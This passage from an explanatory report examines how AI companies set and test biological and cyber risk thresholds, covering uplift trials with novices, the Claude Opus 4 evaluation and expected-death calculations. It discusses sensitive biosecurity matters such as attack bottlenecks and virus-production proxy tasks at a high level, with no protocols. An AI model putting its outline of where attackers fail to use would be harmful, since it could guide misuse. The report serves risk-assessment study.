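This adds up to two sects, one probable lone expert and a handful of governments. Historians could add some failed plots and minor poisonings, but there would still be too few cases to estimate how often each type of attacker succeeds. The known cases are also a biased sample, since amateurs who give up early leave little evidence.

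No novice working alone is known to have caused mass deaths with a biological weapon. One plausible explanation is that many people would have done it but lacked the skill, in which case a model that supplies the skill removes the main protection. Another is that hardly anybody with a basic technical education wanted to, in which case such a model changes much less. The lower thresholds are based on the assumption that skill has been an important barrier. Aum's failure is evidence for this, but Aum was a single, unusually determined group.

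### What a frozen year measures

An attacker's uplift also depends on the year used as the baseline. OpenAI uses 2021 and Anthropic uses 2023, although Anthropic now gives a year only for its upper weapons threshold.

OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, while Anthropic's baseline includes the best models of 2023, such as GPT-4. OpenAI would therefore count the help an attacker could have got from GPT-4 as uplift, but Anthropic would not.

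Some invented numbers show what happens to a frozen baseline as public tools improve. Suppose a test scores an attacker's work from 0 to 100. A novice scores 10 with the tools of 2021, 60 with the best models that anybody can use today, and 62 with a company's new model. Measured against 2021, the new model's uplift is 52 points. Its marginal uplift, over what the novice could already get elsewhere, is 2. The other 50 points are the progress of public tools since 2021. In general:

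*uplift since the frozen year = marginal uplift + progress of public tools since that year*

The last term grows every year, whatever the company does, so eventually almost every competent model will cross the threshold. Suppose that "meaningful" uplift means 30 points. A new model that raises a novice's score from 10 to 45 crosses the threshold, even though rivals' products already raise it to 60.

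OpenAI's published decisions fit this pattern. In April 2025, OpenAI placed o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under version 2 of the framework, below High in all three tracked categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) classifies all three models in the new family, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, as High in biology and chemistry. This is partly because the models had improved a great deal and partly because the baseline year is frozen at 2021. With that baseline, Luna can count as High even if it adds nothing to what other companies' models could already do.

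Whether this is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. A fixed baseline year is right for measuring how much more dangerous the world has become since 2021. Anthropic said it chose 2023 to understand how much risk the current generations of models were creating. But a fixed baseline measures the whole industry's contribution, so it is of little use for judging whether holding back one particular model would make anybody safer.

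The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that a company may be unable to keep to a static standard without industry-wide rules. A fixed year also doesn't account for changes unrelated to AI. For example, if laboratory services became cheaper and easier to buy, an attacker's results would improve, and a careless comparison with 2021 would attribute that improvement to the model.

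The comparison with 2023 is also, as Anthropic conceded, "hard to make in practice". Nobody can restore the internet of an earlier year, and people who have used chatbots for years may have learned things from them that they would not have known in 2021.

### How marginal risk adds up

Marginal risk avoids these problems by comparing each model with what is available at the time, including other companies' models. The Forum calls the main weakness of this approach "risk creep". Suppose again that novices start at 10 points, and that several companies take turns releasing models, each of which raises novices' scores by 4 points over the best model already available. If meaningful uplift means more than 5 points, no release crosses the threshold. After ten releases, novices score 50, yet each company can truthfully say that each of its models made little difference.

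A careless competitor can produce the same effect in one step by releasing a model without safeguards. If that model raises novices from 10 to 50, every later model that raises them to 50 or less has no marginal uplift. The Frontier Model Forum warns that irresponsible developers can shift the baseline for everyone in this way.

In June 2025 Microsoft, like Amazon and Meta, used a current baseline that included models whose weights anyone can download. Meta required an outcome to be "net new" compared with all existing tools, including other frontier models. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for its criteria and also uses the phrase "net new", but it compares the outcome with what someone could achieve with the tools of about 2021 and "without access to frontier AI". An attack that rival models already make possible might therefore be net new for OpenAI but not for Meta.

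OpenAI and Anthropic judge a model's capabilities against a fixed baseline year, but competitors can still affect how they respond. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In 2025, Google had a similar provision for models no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

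OpenAI's conditions would be better at preventing a sudden collapse in standards than a gradual decline, because each adjustment could pass the test of not meaningfully increasing the risk, just as each release in the example stayed below 5 points. The requirement to be more protective than another developer is also easy to meet if that developer has hardly any safeguards.

Anthropic tries to limit the problem through disclosure. Under version 3.4, it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the total risk. If it uses marginal risk to justify going ahead while industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company,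 must approve the report. Readers would then at least see the total risk, which a marginal comparison hides, but no level of total risk would automatically stop the company.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. That would stop a company from falling below its competitors, but if they all lowered their standards together, the baseline would fall too.

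## How is a model tested against such a threshold?

Companies test whether a model knows certain facts, can work out why an experiment failed, or can help somebody write a plan. They have no test for "comparable to COVID-19", so they have to decide what these results mean for the threshold. Getting from the threshold's wording to that decision takes several steps, most of which depend on judgement.

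### From the wording to a decision

For biological weapons, the procedures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published come down to much the same steps:

1. The company writes a threshold, such as significant help for people with a basic technical background.
2. Its specialists choose an attacker and a kind of weapon, and build a threat model around them.
3. They pick out the steps at which this attacker would probably fail without help.
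4. They choose tests that stand in for those steps, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a real weapon. These tests are proxy evaluations.
5. For many of the tests, they fix in advance a score that would count as a warning sign.
6. Experts question the model themselves, and the company weighs all the results together.
7. The company decides whether to treat the threshold as reached and which safeguards to apply.

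For the third step, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists five tasks that are hard enough to be worth testing: using expert-level reasoning to develop ideas for a threat, acquiring materials and equipment, designing the weapon, releasing it, and doing biological research without human help. The Forum also matches test methods to tasks. Question sets can show what a model knows, while trials with non-experts are better for testing whether it can help them when something goes wrong. The Forum found no agreement on which combination of evidence should decide whether a model meets the threshold.

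The past event stops affecting the process between the second step and the third. COVID-19 can still influence which weapons specialists decide to worry about. In 2025, Anthropic concentrated on "biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics", although the threshold it was testing against did not mention pandemics. Once the specialists have listed the hard steps, the death toll no longer matters. A question about a failed experiment has the same correct answer whether the virus in the threat model could kill a thousand people or ten million. Anthropic could replace COVID-19 with the 1918 influenza in its current footnote without changing any of the tests.

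The company therefore assumes an amount of harm before testing starts. Converting a test score back into a number of deaths requires a separate estimate with its own assumptions.

### Why a test can rule a threshold out but not establish it

OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that some evaluations help to show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". Each test covers only one thing that an attacker would need. For example, a model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to be much use to a beginner in a laboratory, but one that answers them all may still give advice that the beginner cannot carry out.

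A low score rules out a dangerous capability only if an attacker needs the skill being tested and cannot hire somebody who has it. The testers must also get the model's best performance, because a low score may only mean that they prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools. Anthropic usually tests a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals are not mistaken for inability.

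Early versions of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and a threshold to account for this uncertainty. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

To show that a model has crossed a threshold, a company needs harder tests, which Anthropic calls "rule-in" evaluations. These require the model to succeed consistently, usually involve trials with people, and take much more work. Most of Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 were of the easier "rule-out" kind, which stop being informative once models pass them. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the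 risk was high.

When OpenAI and Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous capability, they have generally acted as if the model had crossed the lower threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI decided to treat the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, as it had done with ChatGPT agent. Such an announcement is a weaker claim than saying that the company found the capability. Anthropic noted that its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

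### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing them earlier. Its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but the company expected that one of its next models would. The threshold was the lower one, which uses the tools of 2023 as its baseline.

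Anthropic ran its own tests only for biological weapons and relied on government bodies for the other three kinds of weapon the threshold then covered.

The most direct test was an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, which was 2.53 times the internet group's average. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake.

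Anthropic had worked out beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which was within the acceptable range but so close to the limit that Anthropic judged it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

That was sensible given the size of the groups. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages. If the true averages were at opposite ends of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Neither extreme is likely, but nobody could be confident that the true uplift was below 2.8.

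The trial also limited how much uplift could be measured, which Anthropic does not discuss. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect scores from everyone with Opus 4 would have given an uplift of only 4 times, below the 5-times mark. Anthropic gives an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. If this means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also unreachable, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could help to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but on these figures it could hardly have established that it had.

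The other tests of Opus 4 pointed in different directions:

| Test | Mark set in advance | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, which the model did by itself | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
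| 33 questions about biological weapons | As good as experts or better on 27 | Better on 17 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The virology questions were no longer useful because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them, and Anthropic had not thought that model needed stronger protections. On the 33 weapons questions, Sonnet 3.7 had done slightly better than the newer model, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning the newer model. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

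Anthropic had no formula for combining these results. It concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, so it released that model with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 without them. Sonnet 4 had an uplift of only 1.70, but its scores on the two long virology tasks, 55% and 63.5%, fell in the middle zone that was supposed to prompt further evaluation. Anthropic was still doing further work on Sonnet 4 when it published the results, and did not expect the outcome to change.

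### Novices with and without a model

Other researchers have also compared people who have a model with people who have only the internet. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran one of the first such experiments in 2023. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published another in January 2024. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory pilot as well as the planning trial. Two much larger studies appeared in February 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested people at a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested people in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

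| Study | Participants | What some of them had besides the internet | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2023 | Teams playing attackers | A language model | Quality of attack plans | No significant difference |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy of answers, out of 10 | Gains of 0.88 for the PhDs and 0.25 for the students, neither significant |
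| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 people | A version of Claude | Basic laboratory tasks | No sign of uplift |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Several leading models | Accuracy on eight sets of biology problems | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |

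In the computer-based study, ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked through many problems over two months, using models for some problems but not others. Another 47 participants had a technical education and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift ran from 2.63 to 6.87, and even the low end was a large uplift.

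Zhang, Knight and colleagues could compare the novices with experts on four of the eight sets, and novices with models did better on three. The comparison probably favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use a model, while the novices had what the study calls "ample time". Surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. Apparently the novices did not always recognise a good answer, or did not know how to ask for one.

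The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use models and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and received no technical instruction. The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The models had no safety filters and included Opus 4, for which Anthropic had just activated ASL-3.

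Four people with models and five without completed the three core tasks. The model group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 stages, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

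So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence on whether models helped or hindered. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so models could have seriously hindered participants or helped them considerably.

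In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The whole range is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable in May 2025. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first measures whether people finished a laboratory task and the second measures the quality of a written plan. Still, the comparison suggests that Opus 4 helped beginners less with laboratory work than with writing plans.

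### How high scores and small laboratory effects can both be true

An attacker has to get through every step, so a large gain on one step may barely change the overall success rate. Suppose that 20% of beginners can make a sound plan and 10% of those can carry it out, so 2% succeed. A model that raises the first figure to 50% without changing the second raises the success rate to 5%. That is 2.5 times as many successes, but in a trial with 77 people in each group, it means one or two successes without the model and about four with it, a difference the trial could easily miss.

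The user's expertise also matters. Specialists write most test questions, in technical language, and a model answers them directly. A beginner using a model has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and think of the next question. Patwardhan and colleagues' results weakly support this, since the PhDs gained more from GPT-4 than the students did. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to the model. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would not have closed the gap.

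Some laboratory skills are hard to put into words. Both the group with access to models and the group without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with access came to see the models as less useful, while people without it increasingly believed that a model would have helped.

Better models may still make a difference, because manual skill may not be the barrier. Growing cells depends heavily on practical technique, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, many more than the researchers had expected. In Anthropic's pilot, everybody did surprisingly well at basic tasks. The models were least helpful in assembling DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may well make these errors of knowledge less often. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as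 an estimate of the worst case.

The trial was easier than a real attack in that the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It was also harder, because they could work only during the sessions and could not ask another person for help, restrictions that a determined group would not accept.

Timing is a problem for any study of this kind. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. That same month Anthropic, which had co-sponsored the work through the Frontier Model Forum, complained that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. These studies give the most realistic evidence but are also the slowest, so a company that must decide before a release has to rely mainly on question sets, short trials and experts' opinions.

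### Which biological thresholds count as reached

By autumn 2026, both companies were treating their leading models as having reached the lower biological threshold, and neither had announced that a model had reached the upper one. Anthropic now calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| Model | Date | Lower threshold: known weapons | Upper threshold: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Not ruled out | Confidently ruled out |
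| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as reached | Judged not reached |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Treated as reached | Placed at High, below Critical |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Judged reached | Judged not reached, "with some uncertainty" |

Anthropic's wording for the lower threshold has become firmer. In June, it used precautionary wording, writing that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 has them. The laboratory trial cannot support this stronger claim, because the models tested in it were more than a year older. OpenAI still used precautionary wording in July, writing that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High.

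Anthropic's standard of proof for the upper threshold seems to have loosened. In May 2025, its policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, and Anthropic could "confidently rule out" that Opus 4 had reached the upper threshold then in force. Version 3.4 of the policy requires Anthropic to discuss whether it believes a threshold has been crossed. A model just short of the threshold could satisfy the newer requirement but not the older one. Anthropic was much less certain in its judgement of Mythos 5, and under the reasoning it applied to Opus 4, that uncertainty might have been enough for it to treat the upper threshold as reached.

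Questioning by people mostly decided whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the threshold. According to MCNAIR, the model did not show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas, or give technical advice with the right degree of confidence. The newest automated test for the upper threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

Anthropic has since released a newer pair, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents as one underlying model. Fable has strong biological safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement fits a model above the lower threshold, but it doesn't show where the model stands on the upper one, because Anthropic had already restricted models that it placed below the upper threshold.

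OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, are more capable than GPT-5.6, and the baseline is still fixed at 2021, so they presumably count as High in biology too. The Critical finding for GPT-6 Astra was about cybersecurity and does not apply to biology, where the threshold describes different abilities.

### Deciding without a fixed test

Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance on "what evaluations will determine whether risk thresholds have been passed". It had stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024, arguing that they might miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

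The virology questions support this argument. If a company had committed in 2024 to using them as its test, it would have had to declare the threshold crossed as soon as a model beat the experts. Sonnet 3.7 beat them but added little to what beginners could plan. However, a company that decides which evidence counts after seeing the results can choose whatever suits its release schedule. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

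OpenAI still sets scores in advance for its quicker tests, then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. At both companies, therefore, people decide what to do when a model reaches a preset score. Anthropic was more cautious with Opus 4 than the score required, but the same discretion would also allow a company to be less cautious.

Outsiders can tell whether a company was cautious or lenient only if it publishes both the test's cutoff and the result, as Anthropic did for the planning trial. Anthropic withholds some of its other cutoffs and results because they are sensitive, and shares the full assessment only with its outside testers.

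## Can a test result be turned into expected deaths?

Researchers have turned test results into expected deaths, but only by adding numbers that no test of a model can supply. The calculation itself is short:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds*

To estimate how many deaths a model adds, an analyst calculates the expected deaths with and without the model and subtracts. Suppose that ten groups a year try a certain attack, 1% of them succeed, and each success kills 5,000 people. That gives 500 expected deaths a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 12 and the success rate to 3%, expected deaths rise to 1,800 a year, so the model adds 1,300. "Expected" means the average over many years. Even with the model, about two years in three would pass without a successful attack, and at least 5,000 people would die in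 each of the other years.

A severity threshold such as OpenAI's "thousands of people" concerns only the last term.

### Where the numbers come from

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) works through the whole calculation for one kind of biological attack, in which a person or a very small group starts an epidemic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), part of a project led by SaferAI, does the same for nine kinds of cyberattack. The two papers had quite different evidence for each term in the calculation.

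| Term | Righetti, on epidemics | Murray and colleagues, on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Population figures, and a judgement of how many capable people would try | Crime data and case studies; experts judge how AI changes them |
| Probability of success | An imagined trial result for the laboratory work; judgement for the rest | Past incidents where data exist; experts infer the change from test scores |
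| Harm if successful | Death tolls of natural epidemics | Past losses; experts judge how AI changes them |

History is most useful for estimating the last term. Nobody has deliberately started an epidemic of the kind Righetti considers, but records of natural epidemics go back centuries. History is least useful for estimating the number of biological attempts, because so few people have tried. Tests directly inform only the probability of success, and usually just one part of it.

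### What the forecasters said

Researchers can also ask people for the probability of the whole event instead of estimating each term separately. The largest such survey on language models and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025). It covered 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then said how their estimate would change if AI had certain abilities.

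The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Test-takers have to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The institute examined safeguards in a separate scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median in this scenario was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

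Multiplying these medians by the 100,000 deaths in the question gives expected deaths per year:

| Scenario | Median annual probability | Expected deaths per year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| No stated AI capability | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches the best team of virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

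The stated capability therefore adds 1,200 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards prevent 850 in the scenario used to assess them. Both figures are minimums because the estimates count only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people.

The institute's charts give a confidence interval for each median, which indicates how precisely the survey measured the middle answer, not how much the experts disagreed. The best figures on disagreement come from a later survey by the same institute. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In their version, an outbreak could also qualify by causing $1 trillion in damage.

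The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, the lower quartile implies 5 expected deaths a year and the upper quartile 1,000, a 200-fold difference. In the first survey, the AI capability had changed the median only fivefold. If a company wanted to set a limit in expected deaths, its estimate would depend far more on which forecaster it chose than on its model's test result.

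There is also reason to doubt estimates of how many times a capability would multiply the risk, though forecasters who disagree about the starting risk might still agree on this multiplier. The institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best virologists by April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Based on the earlier forecasts, the median for 2028 should then have been about 1.5%, but Parry and colleagues' survey, conducted after o3's result, found a median of 0.3%. The respondents were different people, and some may not have known about o3. Still, the comparison suggests that forecasters find a test result more alarming when they imagine it than after it has happened.

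### Putting a trial result into the formula

Parry and colleagues asked their questions because of a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. In that trial, 5.2% of novices succeeded with models and 6.6% succeeded without them. Before the results were known, the median forecaster expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. When 65 of the respondents learned the results, 26 lowered their forecast of the chance of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast among these 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

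The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the annual risk of an outbreak was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would thus roughly double the risk and add about 400 expected deaths a year, assuming an outbreak of the minimum size.

Righetti's calculation uses six parameters to show what else an outbreak depends on: how many people have a given level of education, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would get past the practical obstacles and the police, how many would try each year, how often a release would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti then imagined two test results. In one, a trial finds that models enable an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.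 In the other, models help such people write attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory.

With both results, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, largely because Righetti assumes that a graduate is much less likely to try than someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology. These figures exclude the effect of any safeguards.

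The 90% range for the second total runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and gave their own estimates, with a median of 8,000 and a range from 550 to 250,000. The two sets of estimates agree closely for such a subject, but the reviewers had already read Righetti's draft, which Righetti acknowledges may have anchored them.

Hong and colleagues did not find a gain close to 10 percentage points, but their confidence interval for the success rate with models extends to about 17%, which would just allow one. The best laboratory evidence so far is therefore compatible with Righetti's baseline and, barely, with the laboratory half of the more dangerous scenario.

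No trial measures how many people would want to attack. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Adding the assumption that one graduate in a million would attempt an attack each year raised expected deaths above 100,000. A company could therefore measure laboratory uplift perfectly and still be wrong about expected deaths by a factor of ten. The attempt rate is a judgement about motives, and it might depend on AI, because people may be more willing to attempt something that a model has made easier.

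Righetti's 14,000 is also lower than the expected number of deaths, because it is the median of many simulations, each of which draws a random value for every parameter from its range. The expected value is the mean, which is higher than the median when a few simulations produce enormous tolls. Multiplying Righetti's central values, a 1.05% chance and 2.5 million deaths, gives about 26,000 deaths a year. If the simulated totals roughly follow a log-normal distribution, as is common for estimates of this kind, the mean would be nearly 60,000. Anyone who compares such figures with a limit has to specify whether the limit applies to the median or the mean.

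### Nine cyberattacks in dollars

Harm from cyberattacks should be easier to estimate, because criminals commit them all the time. Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and measured harm as economic loss per year. They split the first term of the formula in two, giving each scenario four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability of success, and the damage per success.

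The baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. Murray and colleagues drew it from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies, press reports and case studies, mostly covering the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. A specialist reviewed each baseline and could correct it. Even here the record has large gaps, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Sources also give very different values for the same statistic.

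Murray and colleagues estimated the probability that each attack succeeds by dividing the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They assumed that the attacker must complete every step, so the probabilities multiply. If each of five steps works 70% of the time, the attack succeeds 17% of the time. If AI raises every step to 80%, the attack succeeds 33% of the time, nearly twice as often. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who overestimates each of the four factors twofold overestimates the annual loss sixteenfold.

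The next step was to estimate each factor from a test score. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had asked cybersecurity experts for probability estimates based on results from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Murray and colleagues added BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid rewards for. They described a task to the experts and asked how many attackers there would be if a model could solve it, how often they would try, how likely each step would be to work, and how much damage they would do.

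Nine of the 43 invited experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop, then estimated again. Because one scenario required 50 such estimates from every expert, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts for all nine scenarios. A human specialist checked the model's answers for implausible values.

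The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Some of that reduction is an artefact. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time might hinder a skilled attacker, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

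On the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large for the human experts as for the simulated ones. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave a figure with AI that was only a third of it.

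The tests add further uncertainty, because the largest increase in the study has the weakest connection to what they measure. AI increased the expected loss most in the phishing scenario, because the simulated experts thought models were good at writing personal messages and researching victims. Neither benchmark measures these skills, so the experts had to guess how persuasive a model is from how well it solves hacking puzzles.

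Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts who disagree could see which factor they disagree about, which is hard to do with a phrase such as "meaningful uplift". The numbers are also out of date. The best published score on BountyBench was 12.5% in October 2025, but in 2026 GPT-6 Astra broke into a current browser without help. That model is presumably closer to the project's other setting, in which AI can solve every task in both benchmarks. The estimated losses in that setting were significantly higher, and the human experts were less certain of them.

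### How far companies do this

No company's framework contained a complete version of this calculation when Stelling and colleagues evaluated the twelve that existed. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the criterion, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. One or two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the results for consistency.

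Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. In risk analysis, which includes this calculation, it would have scored only 39%, so companies have less to learn from each other there than in any other area.

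One criterion is whether a company states the risk it will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity, and no company does. OpenAI and Magic received 10% for defining severe harm partly in numbers, and Meta received 10% for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks. NVIDIA's definition of risk, "likelihood x severity x observability", resembles this formula, but Stelling and colleagues found no apparent connection between it and particular risk scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms in words, from low to very high.

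Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promise, so a company that calculates expected harm internally, or in a document about one model, gets no credit. They rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates version 3.0 and the risk report published with it in February 2026. SaferAI also has a stake in the result, because it helped G42 write its framework, and three of the people who scored companies on quantifying risk also worked on the cyber models, which are an attempt to show how to do it.

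The companies' main objection is that developers have too little data to estimate probabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum raised against risk thresholds in general. Individual companies have made narrower versions of this objection. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2024 that translating their trial's results into a calibrated risk threshold had proved difficult. Cohere leaves radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI out of its framework partly because it considers the methods for studying their likelihood immature. The wide ranges in the biological and cyber estimates support the objection. But a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes down a number, and without a number, outsiders cannot tell whether that level has changed.

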